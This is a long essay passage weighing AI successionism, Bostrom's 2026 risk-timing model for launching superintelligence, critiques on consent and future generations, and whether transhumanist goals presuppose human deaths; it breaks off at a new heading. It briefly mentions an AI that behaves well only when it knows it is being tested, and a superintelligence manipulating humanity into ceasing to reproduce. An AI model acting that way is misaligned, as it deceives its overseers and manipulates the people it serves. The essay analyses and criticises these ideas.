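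People can worry about extinction without valuing the future as longtermists do. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published studies of 2,507 people, including members of the British and American public, using a version of Parfit's thought experiment. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. In the basic version, only about 23 per cent of the American participants thought, as Parfit did, that the larger difference was between the two catastrophes. The share rose to about 77 per cent when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise enjoy a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. The researchers didn't specify whether AIs would inherit the Earth, so the results don't show how many people would think good successors made up for the loss.

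People are also wary of enhancement. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about the widespread use of brain chip implants that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Thirteen per cent thought this would be a good idea for society and 56 per cent a bad one, while the rest weren't sure. Twenty per cent said they would want an implant themselves. The question was about implants for healthy people, so the answers don't apply to Neuralink's current trials with paralysed patients.

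The best-known studies on mind uploading explain people's attitudes rather than measure how common they are. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported experiments in which 952 participants read a story about a scientist who transfers his mind to another medium, then judged his actions. Participants more prone to disgust tended to condemn the transfer, and those familiar with science fiction tended to approve. The samples weren't representative, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the public would upload.

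The polls suggest that a politician who openly proposed replacing humanity would win little support. But successionists may not need votes if the people who build AI can act without public approval.

### Why the view might spread among AI builders

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit explains why people would adopt successionism whether or not it is true. He thinks it is false and dangerous, but mostly sets that aside. In his account, most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought that machines will make their abilities obsolete, and they have grown up with the idea that technological progress is good. These thoughts are uncomfortable to hold together. A belief that the disaster would be a triumph, with the builders as its heroes,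 removes the discomfort, so people will be inclined to keep it and pass it on.

According to Kulveit, the ideas that could lead people to accept AI replacing humanity already exist. Some stories make humans seem hardly worth saving, and others present AIs as our children or as victims of bigotry. If people also think the outcome is inevitable, nobody has to feel responsible for it. He adds that AI systems may spread mild versions of these ideas when they talk to users about partnership or their own moral status. He doesn't claim that most AI builders become successionists. He says many ease their discomfort about building AI by telling themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build it first.

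A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that one could write a very similar analysis of AI safety. Believing that the world is in danger, and that you belong to the small group who can save it, also makes you a hero. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat similar concerns about the spread of pessimism. The objection shows why explaining a belief's appeal can't count against the belief, since people can adopt a true belief because it is comforting.

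Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) offers a rival explanation, attributing support for replacement to a crisis in humanism. If human ability and agency are the foundation of all value, it is hard to say what remains once machines do everything better, and some people conclude that nothing does. On this account, support for replacement depends on how seriously people take the prospect of superhuman AI, whereas on Kulveit's account, people who are helping to build it have an extra motive to support replacement.

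A survey could test Kulveit's explanation against Palladium's by comparing people who build advanced AI with people who expect it just as firmly but don't work on it, such as forecasters and safety campaigners. If Kulveit is right, the builders should be more likely to accept replacement. Palladium's explanation predicts little difference. To reliably distinguish a 5 per cent acceptance rate from a 10 per cent one by the usual statistical standards, the survey would need about 430 people in each group.

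The results could still mislead if successionists are more willing to take jobs at AI companies. To check this, researchers could question new employees before they start and again two years later. If Kulveit is right, some will come to accept replacement by AI after they join, and this will happen more often among those who think their work is dangerous.

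## Risking existing lives to extend them: Bostrom's 2026 calculation

Successionists accept human extinction for the sake of the minds that would come after us. Someone who cares only about people now alive might also accept a large risk of extinction, because nearly all of those people will die within a century anyway unless medicine improves drastically. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated that, on some assumptions, a risk above 90 per cent would be worth taking if superintelligence could cure ageing.

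Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a bypass operation, and prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that opponents of AI development often make. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. Surgery might kill them at once, but if it works they gain many years of better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning by saying that one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and he expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing.

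Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and digital minds with moral status. He thinks these are important but wanted to make some simpler points first. Uploading might allow far longer lives than a cure for ageing would, but his calculation doesn't include it.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

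Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounds the result. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of healthy adults in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year in rich countries, for as long as they lived. Their average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

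Now suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. The launch raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general condition also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. Quality of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. At a constant death rate m, people live another 1/m years on average, so m₀ is 1/40 if they have 40 years left without superintelligence, and m₁ is 1/1,400 if they have 1,400 years left after a successful launch. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent.

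If superintelligence added only 20 years, m₁ would be 1/60 and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it made life neither longer nor better, the threshold would be zero.

A 33 per cent risk to 8 billion people means 2.7 billion expected deaths. A 97 per cent risk means 7.76 billion, and raises the average remaining life only from 40 years to 42. In this model, smaller risks are clearly worth taking. A 20 per cent risk means 1.6 billion expected deaths, about as many as ordinary causes produce in 26 years, but it raises the average remaining life to 1,120 years.

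Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) said that, by the study's logic, superintelligence would be mathematically justifiable even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. Bostrom has since told a critic that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy. He said it doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, because it leaves out much else that matters.

### How long to wait

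Delay might make superintelligence safer, but some people will die waiting for it. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Another year's wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived a launch. If r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, his formula implies that we should wait as long as the risk is above

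(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk today is 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of it each year, the formula gives a threshold of 32 per cent, which the risk would reach in 8.8 years. Waiting until then gives an average remaining life of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once. The table gives the best wait in years for other cases.

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
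|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

In the model, a long wait makes sense only when the risk is very high and safety improves slowly, because fast research would soon finish the work. But if research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little, and it is better to launch while more people are still alive to benefit.

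To make the model more realistic, Bostrom then allows for the fact that people may care less about benefits that come later. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might bring, which lengthens the best wait in the 50 per cent case from 8.8 to 15.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, people lose more with each year of delay, and the best wait falls to 5.7 years. But however good the later life is, people should still wait if the risk is above 52 per cent, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

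People may also value their first extra decades more than their last ones. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When Bostrom allows for this, using a typical figure from health economics, the best wait in the same example rises again to about nine years.

All these waits are probably too short, because the model gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. That would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual number is 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8 per cent of the population. With a constant death rate of 0.8 per cent and no discounting, the best wait in the example would be 28 years, and the risk at launch would be 12 per cent instead of 32 per cent. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, so the best wait is somewhere between 9 and 28 years.

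### Who should want to hurry

The best launch date also depends on age and health. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so a year's delay barely reduces her life expectancy. An 85-year-old might die before the launch. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and often less time to wait. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for the world as a whole is also earlier.

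This depends on who counts as worst off. If about seventy years is a full life, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and giving them priority would justify a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He thinks extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because they now tend to bring illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

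### A fast approach and a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could test the real system instead of weaker predecessors and could use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that.

If the risk is 20 per cent and a year of research removes 5 per cent of it, the risk falls by one percentage point. In Bostrom's model, about 2 per cent of people die that year who would have survived a launch, so the wait isn't worthwhile. If work on a finished system removes half the risk in a year, the same wait lowers it by ten percentage points. A pause is therefore worth most after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely.

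Hurrying to reach that point can also be worthwhile. In one scenario, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but at some level of initial risk it is best to launch it after only 1.3 years, including any pause. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the slow part lasts months or a few years.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. People would launch soon after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. A system with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone would have an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, so the tests are better at detecting very dangerous systems than at distinguishing fairly dangerous ones from safe ones. Bostrom's model doesn't include an AI that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested.

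In the main versions of these models, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so rushing towards AGI carries no danger of its own. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, borrows Bostrom's idea that a later pause may be worth more, but counts danger from every month a model is in use and from every advance to a stronger one, so a pause at the end can't undo the risks already taken. In one of Gan's scenarios, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance could fall to 8 per cent if a company first put all its computing power into safety, then developed AI at the original pace with much of its computing power still going to safety. This requires safety research to be productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. The same uncertainty affects r in Bostrom's formula.

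A short pause also needs someone willing to make it. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he estimates that present leads are only a few months. He worries more about government bans and treaties, which might become permanent, push the work into secret military projects, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate until progress resumes explosively. These worries are reasonable, but they leave the plan dependent on rivals showing restraint when finishing first would be most tempting. He does suggest that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

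### From ten million years to five months

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point justified a delay of more than 10 million years. In the simplest 2026 timing model, once the risk is low, the same cut justifies a delay of about five months. The figures differ so much because the 2026 model measures a delay against the 40 years that the average living person has left, rather than against the whole future. Bostrom hasn't withdrawn the earlier result. He cites it in a footnote and postpones a new analysis that counts future generations.

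In the 2026 paper, Bostrom is willing to risk everyone's death for the chance to extend existing lives. His argument rests on an older transhumanist hope, the defeat of ageing, and successors play no part in it. In his calculation, an AI that killed everyone and then built a flourishing machine civilisation would be no better than one that left the planet empty. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless but agrees that Bostrom isn't siding with people who want AIs to replace humanity.

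### Consent

In the surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few developers or governments might decide on superintelligence for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

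In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that analysing the options can help a patient choose, and that one can study the consequences of each choice without settling who should make it. That is reasonable, but his own results make it harder to postpone the question of consent. If the old gain from an early launch and the young would do better to wait, launching early makes some people risk death for the benefit of others, and a population average can't show whether that is fair to them.

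### The assumed lifespan

On a podcast in November 2026, Bostrom called his estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible. Even with an estimate of 200 years, the threshold in the simple model is as high as 80 per cent.

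A more important assumption is that everyone gets the treatment. If only 1 per cent of people received it and everyone else still had 40 years left, the average remaining life would be under 54 years, and the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. The other 99 per cent would have risked their lives without gaining any extra years. Unequal access also weakens the argument from priority to the worst off, since poor people might face the same risk as everyone else but get the treatment last or not at all.

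Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years* mentions experimental work on resetting cells to a younger state and clearing cells that have stopped dividing. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, humanity could wait 50 years with fewer deaths than occur in ten years at today's rate. But he treats this as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Anyone who accepts his argument therefore has a strong reason to fund ageing research, which could save the same lives without the risk that superintelligence poses to everyone.

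### Children, descendants and a world that goes on

People care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom considers grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake and younger people who would hurry for their parents' sake, and thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. His comparison covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also want their families to continue after them, or don't want the world to end.

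When readers raised this, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said that they belong in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. This is a large concession, because the wishes belong to existing people, whose interests the paper is supposed to count. Even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. In the example with a 50 per cent risk and 5 per cent yearly progress, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make human survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16 per cent instead of 32.

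Some readers also said that people want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing our minds, and that most people already don't understand the technology around them.

### The narrow moral basis

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also represent the share of humanity that dies at launch. A critic used this to propose a different bargain, in which 97 per cent of people certainly die and the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The simple model gives this the same value as the original bargain, in which there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, yet almost everyone would call the critic's version monstrous. If later generations matter at all, the original is even worse in one respect, because it will probably leave nobody to have children.

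Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. Both points are sound, but they depend on moral considerations that the calculation leaves out. The first is also weaker if the developers know that their system may well kill everyone.

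Death is also the worst possible outcome in the models, since people either die after a launch or go on to lives of positive value. Several readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. Including even a small chance of such outcomes would lower the risk worth taking.

Another reader objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on a small chance of their own immortality, in which case we would probably not exist. Bostrom generally answers that he wouldn't defend the paper's moral view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" whose members represent different ethical theories, so its implications are worth working out. He also thinks that governments come closer to serving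 existing citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. That may be true, but a government that gives future people less weight can still care a great deal about whether any will exist.

Haggstrom regards the paper's limited scope as a way to avoid responsibility. He says the paper argues for speed, and that anyone who objects will be told it only explores one moral view. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postponing the one that counts future generations, and he worries that AI executives will use it to justify racing ahead. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When another critic predicted that people would cite it as a case for acceleration anyway, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

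## Whether these goals presuppose human deaths

In his 2026 calculation, Bostrom openly accepts a risk to everyone's life for the sake of people already alive. Critics of transhumanism accuse people who hope for posthuman successors of quietly accepting that the rest of humanity will die.

Torres argues in Truthdig that our species will die out if we build a superintelligence nobody can control, and also if we build one its makers can control, because they will use it to create posthumans. Torres calls this a "deeply anti-human worldview" and says that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct". Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally* extends the charge to technology leaders including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Musk is an odd target, since Larry Page once called him a speciesist for siding with humans.

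In an earlier attack on longtermism, Torres imagined a choice between two buttons. The first would save a billion people from electrocution, and the second would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Torres took Bostrom's arithmetic to mean that we should press the second, and summed up the message as "Sacrifice those people!"

*The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), by the poet and critic Adam Kirsch, and *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science journalist Adam Becker, make related charges. Ćirković (2026) reviews them together in *The penalty of Adams*. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade whom Bostrom thanked for comments on the 2002 paper, dislikes both books, especially Becker's, but quotes them at some length.

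Kirsch groups transhumanists with radical environmentalists who want humans to give up most of the Earth. He says both "attack the very achievements that humanists cherish" and seek "a world without us". Becker complains of something closer to neglect. He thinks humanity's greatest problems are social ones that more technology is unlikely to solve, and he writes scornfully of Silicon Valley's leaders "and their kept futurists". In Ćirković's hostile summary, Becker's main thesis is that the people who study existential dangers are themselves existentially dangerous. Someone could be guilty of everything Becker alleges without wanting anything like a world without humans.

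### Five ways of accepting deaths

"Accepting casualties" can mean at least five things:

- **Intending deaths.** Someone wants people to die, or uses their deaths as a means. Torres describes the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged radicals to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases for the sake of the biosphere.
- **Holding deaths necessary.** Someone believes that the goal is out of reach unless people die, and may deeply regret it.
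- **Accepting a risk of deaths.** Someone would go ahead although people may die, as Bostrom would in his 2026 model.
- **Accepting some deaths to prevent more.** A government bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the night shift will die, because it expects the weapons to kill far more people.
- **Counting deaths as small beside the future.** Someone thinks that eight billion deaths would be terrible, but that the loss of all later generations would be far worse.

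These attitudes often occur separately. A strict pacifist could accept all of the longtermists' calculations and still refuse to kill one person. The Gaia Liberation Front intends for everyone to die but has no posthuman goals. Much of Torres's evidence concerns how people rank losses, while words like "sacrifice" suggest that they are prepared to kill.

### Taking the premise away

We can test whether a goal presupposes deaths by changing the argument for it. We replace any premise that allows people to die for the goal with a rule that nobody may kill others for it, or expose them to a substantial risk of death, without their agreement. If the conclusion still follows, the goal doesn't presuppose deaths. The rule is limited to substantial risks because a ban on all risk would also forbid building bridges.

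The case for enhancement clearly does not presuppose human deaths, since more intelligent researchers could help solve alignment without anyone dying. Adults who volunteer for gene editing could die in early trials, as volunteers in other medical trials occasionally do. Embryo selection is harder to judge, because when a couple picks one embryo out of ten, the clinic may eventually discard the other nine. Anyone who believes an embryo is a person has to count those losses as human deaths, though the same objection applies to ordinary fertility treatment.

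Merger also passes if we treat the arrival of powerful AI as a forecast. Musk and Altman argue that powerful AI is coming anyway and that merging with it would let humans keep up. The danger to life comes from the AI their other companies build. Torres quotes Altman as saying in 2015, perhaps half jokingly, that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. But a developer who followed the rule would have to make sure an AI was safe before building it, which would give people less reason to merge with it for protection.

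Whether an uploading plan passes depends on consent. Even if a destructive scan is death, a volunteer who understands that possibility has agreed to it, so a plan to upload a few willing researchers passes. People who object to assisted dying may think that consent isn't enough. A plan to upload everyone would fail if the planners uploaded even one person who had refused.

Yudkowsky's argument for successors with human values does not require killing people either. If most possible minds would create a worthless future, whoever builds our successors should give them the right values, even if humans live alongside them forever. Carlsmith and Alexander object to killing on separate grounds. Christiano would have to add a rule against it, because his definition of a good successor leaves out what happens to people on Earth. Shiller wants humanity replaced, but his proposal does not require killing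 either, because he asks for better successors and a voluntary decline in births.

Succession fails as a goal only if it is unconditional. Sutton says we should not resist succession, and Verdon wants intelligence to grow as fast as possible in whatever material suits it. But if an AI is about to kill us to take over, the rule forbids anyone to release it, and we have every reason to resist. That leaves only the advice not to resist an AI that takes over peacefully. Hanson expects no killing soon, but he opposes the restrictions that would guard against it, so his argument also requires people to accept a risk.

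| Goal | Does the argument survive the rule? | How deaths could still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Yes | Failed treatments, and discarded embryos for those who count them as people |
| Merger | Yes | Through the AI that its advocates build in the meantime |
| Uploading | Yes, for volunteers | Pressure on people who don't want a destructive scan |
| Succession on conditions | Yes, though some versions need an added rule against killing | Successors that fail to meet the conditions |
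| Unconditional succession | No | Through the takeover itself |

Someone whose argument doesn't presuppose human deaths might still be willing to let people die, so we also have to look at what the main figures have written about deaths.

### Mere ripples

Critics often quote a sentence from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. He lists past disasters, including Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, and writes that they are tragic for the people immediately affected, but that for humankind as a whole "even the worst of these catastrophes are mere ripples". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that on this scale neither world wars nor the enslavement of much of the world would register.

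In this passage, Bostrom is explaining why people handle existential risks badly. We learned to cope with epidemics and wars by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Shortly before the passage, he guards against the reading his critics give it. He calls a global disaster "endurable" if humanity could recover from it, but adds that this doesn't make it acceptable. One of his examples is a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, which he says would be extremely horrible.

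This context doesn't excuse everything in the passage. Bostrom claims that these catastrophes haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness, which is plausible for Chernobyl, but smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. He also claims that they haven't determined the long-term fate of our species. Yet two paragraphs later he identifies the first atomic explosion, which resulted from the Second World War, as the first existential risk that humans created. In another version of the passage, he kept the comparison to ripples but left out the claim about total suffering.

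Bostrom counts past deaths as small beside the whole of history, but he doesn't recommend causing any. His point about trial and error would be just as strong without that comparison.

Bostrom comes closer to accepting deaths later in the paper. He imagines that a laboratory has built a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom, that other laboratories will soon have one, and that someone could use it to destroy the biosphere. Most countries agree to regulate the technology, but a few refuse. If persuasion fails, he would have the others use force, even against a country that has attacked nobody. He says they should use no more force than they need and might compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility. Here he clearly accepts some deaths to prevent more, and the reason he gives is that humankind could be destroyed.

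### Yudkowsky's trade-off

Yudkowsky has given his critics better evidence. Truthdig quotes his exchange with Daniel Faggella about superintelligences that still care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun. Yudkowsky said that if "sacrificing all of humanity" were the only way to get them, and a reliable one, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". He insisted that we don't face that choice.

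Yudkowsky doesn't think that human deaths are necessary, and he has spent much of his career trying to prevent them. But he has said what he would choose if they were necessary, and his answer, as Truthdig quotes it, doesn't allow for objections from the world's eight billion people. Torres infers that he doesn't care whether our species survives. That inference goes too far, because people can sacrifice things they value. His answer does show that he would give up humanity's survival for something else, which readers of his warnings about extinction might not expect.

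Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as musing that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park, and reads this as a callous wish to be rid of us. The quotation has gaps, but what remains suggests something milder. Yudkowsky has just described happy beings living in a computing fabric powered by the Sun, and he then wonders whether people might have enough "real sentiment" to leave the Earth as a park. If people are sentimental enough to preserve the Earth, they are presumably still alive somewhere else. He doesn't say where they would live, or whether anyone could refuse to move.

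### Airstrikes and survivors

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in Time magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that the open letter calling for a six-month pause asked for too little. Futurism reprints his harshest lines, which advise governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. In the Time article, he also wanted allied nuclear powers to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary.

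Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear attack if they wouldn't stop developing advanced AI. He replied that he instead wanted allied countries to bomb the offending data centre with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He still thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first made sense. He also denied that he was calling for violence. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been honest about the harm this can do, including sanctions that starve families and wars that kill people outright.

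The article's wording fits this explanation, but another of his posts is harder to explain away. When someone asked him how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive, in close contact and with a sustainable food supply, to form a viable reproductive population with room to spare. So long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post because he worried people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

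How far this answer depends on his hopes for the stars is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that unrestrained AI has a probability q of killing everyone. Enforcing a ban removes that danger but brings a probability r of a war that kills a share w of humanity. If we count only people now alive, enforcement saves lives on average when

r × w < q.

Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95 per cent. If q is exactly 95 per cent, this rule would justify even a war that was certain to happen, as long as more than 5 per cent of people, or 400 million, survived it. The estimates Torres gives of the smallest viable human population range from 150 to 40,000. So if a war were certain to happen and would leave 100,000 survivors, only the value of later generations could justify it. In less extreme cases, someone who cared nothing for later generations would reach the same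 conclusion as Yudkowsky.

The weight given to future generations affects the conclusion more when AI is less dangerous. If q is 10 per cent, the rule permits accepting the certainty of war only if the war would kill fewer than 800 million people. Someone who gave later generations overwhelming weight might accept a war that killed billions to remove the same risk. Those generations don't have to be posthuman, since ordinary people living on Earth for another million years would provide much the same reason to accept the war.

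Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which raises the question of what to do about a country that ignores it. This question might arise more often under Torres's ban than under Yudkowsky and Soares's, which they hope to lift one day. Torres could reject military force, but would then have to accept a greater risk that somebody builds superintelligence.

### War and medicine

Governments have long accepted some deaths to prevent more. The smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, and health authorities kept using it because the disease killed about three in ten people who caught it.

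Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which killed eleven people. He thinks that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Some historians argue that the attack led Iraq to pursue a larger, secret weapons programme, so it is an uncertain guide to what bombing a data centre would achieve.

Nuclear deterrence involves far larger numbers of people. A country that promises to retaliate after an attack is threatening to kill millions, most of them civilians, hoping it will never have to. But threatening a catastrophe to prevent it is different from preferring it to the alternative, and Yudkowsky's deleted post was about which outcome he would prefer.

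Doctors also work under conditions that nobody has met for AI. Patients usually agree to a treatment and expect to benefit from it themselves, and trials on a few people reveal many of its dangers before doctors offer it to everyone. A cleaner in a forbidden data centre has none of these protections when it is bombed, and neither does anyone on Earth when a company launches a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

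Ordinary policy has no close counterpart to counting deaths as small beside the far future. Many cost-benefit analyses instead discount benefits that arrive later. At 3 per cent a year, saving a life in 500 years' time is worth less than a millionth of saving one now. Discounting of this kind would not support describing a world war as "mere ripples", but it might support an airstrike to prevent one.

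### How the species could end without killing

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if no more people were born. As Torres explains, Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction", which is roughly involuntary, from "dying-extinction", and considers only dying-extinction acceptable. *Homo sapiens* could end without killing in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to decide to end the species.

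If everyone chose alterations that eventually made their descendants a new species, our species would end without anyone dying early. As with Shiller's voluntary decline, a small minority who refused could keep the species going. Over time, though, few might feel free to refuse. Parents might enhance their children because other parents had done so, and in a society that agreed with Yudkowsky, having an unenhanced child might look like neglect.

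Torres points out that humanity could go extinct even if some people kept having children, because a birth rate that stays below replacement, about 2.1 children per woman, eventually has the same result as no births at all. If women everywhere had 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. A population of eight billion would then fall below 40,000, the highest of Torres's estimates for a viable population, in 37 generations, or about 1,100 years. In 2002 Bostrom listed a gradual loss of fertility among the hazards that seemed too unlikely to destroy humanity. More than half of the world's countries now have birth rates below replacement, though a thousand years leaves plenty of time for them to rise again.

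Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists could accept this if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, but Torres gives this AI a "superpower" for social manipulation. It would be very hard for anyone, including the people it persuaded, to tell whether the arguments or the manipulation had convinced them.

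Humans might also lose economic and political power. Bostrom's 2002 paper distinguishes two ways in which one type of being can outcompete another. In the relative sense, the loser's share of all resources shrinks. If humans kept everything they own while the world economy doubled every year, they would own about 0.1 per cent of it after ten years, but nobody would be poorer. In the absolute sense, the loser's possessions shrink until that type dies out.

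Humans' loss of power could begin peacefully and still kill people. If machines bid up the price of land and energy, and people could no longer earn a wage, anyone without property might starve even though nobody had decided to harm them. Voters who still had enough political power could prevent this by taxing the machines' owners.

### Whether new forms eliminate old ones

Ćirković replies to Kirsch that evolutionary progress doesn't require earlier forms to die out. Bacteria and other cells without nuclei survived the arrival of cells with nuclei, and found more places to live than before. Birds and lizards survived the rise of mammals. He concludes that a world with posthumans could still contain people like us. He also says most living transhumanists regard the extinction of ordinary humanity as neither necessary nor desirable. He cites no survey for this, but most arguments for posthuman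 goals don't require anyone to die.

His examples show that deaths aren't necessary, but they are much weaker evidence that deaths are unlikely. They concern enormous groups of species, and such a group can survive even if most of its members don't. Neanderthals are a closer comparison for *Homo sapiens*. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our ancestors' spread through Europe, and left some of their DNA in the people who replaced them. Researchers disagree about the cause, but competition for the same food and land is one of the leading explanations.

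Old and new forms coexist most easily when they need different things. Oxygen poisons some microbes, but they still thrive in mud and in our intestines, where there is little of it. Machines might likewise do much of their work in space, where few humans want to live. On Earth, though, they already use land, water and electricity that people also want.

The appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper describes "hobbyists", beings that spend some of their resources on unproductive things they enjoy and so grow more slowly than beings that spend everything on growth. Bostrom feared that hobbyists would go extinct unless property rights were nearly perfect, in which case they would merely own a shrinking share of the total. The only remedy might be to shape the competition, for example by taxing everyone who isn't a hobbyist. That would work only under a single authority at the highest level, because any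 society that refused to subsidise its hobbyists would eventually outgrow the rest. Humans could therefore survive alongside posthumans, as Ćirković expects, but protecting them might take a world government.

Ćirković also concedes a good deal to his opponents. He says that our values might survive even if nobody of our biological form were left, and he doesn't think that humanity "disappears" if it turns into something better. Torres would call that outcome terminal extinction, and could fairly cite Ćirković as a transhumanist untroubled by it.

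He is unfair to accuse Becker of inconsistency for calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while also wanting rules to stop companies from developing it. Companies can waste a fortune and hurt many people while trying to build something impossible, so someone who thinks they will fail may still have good reasons to regulate the attempt.

### Torres's own view

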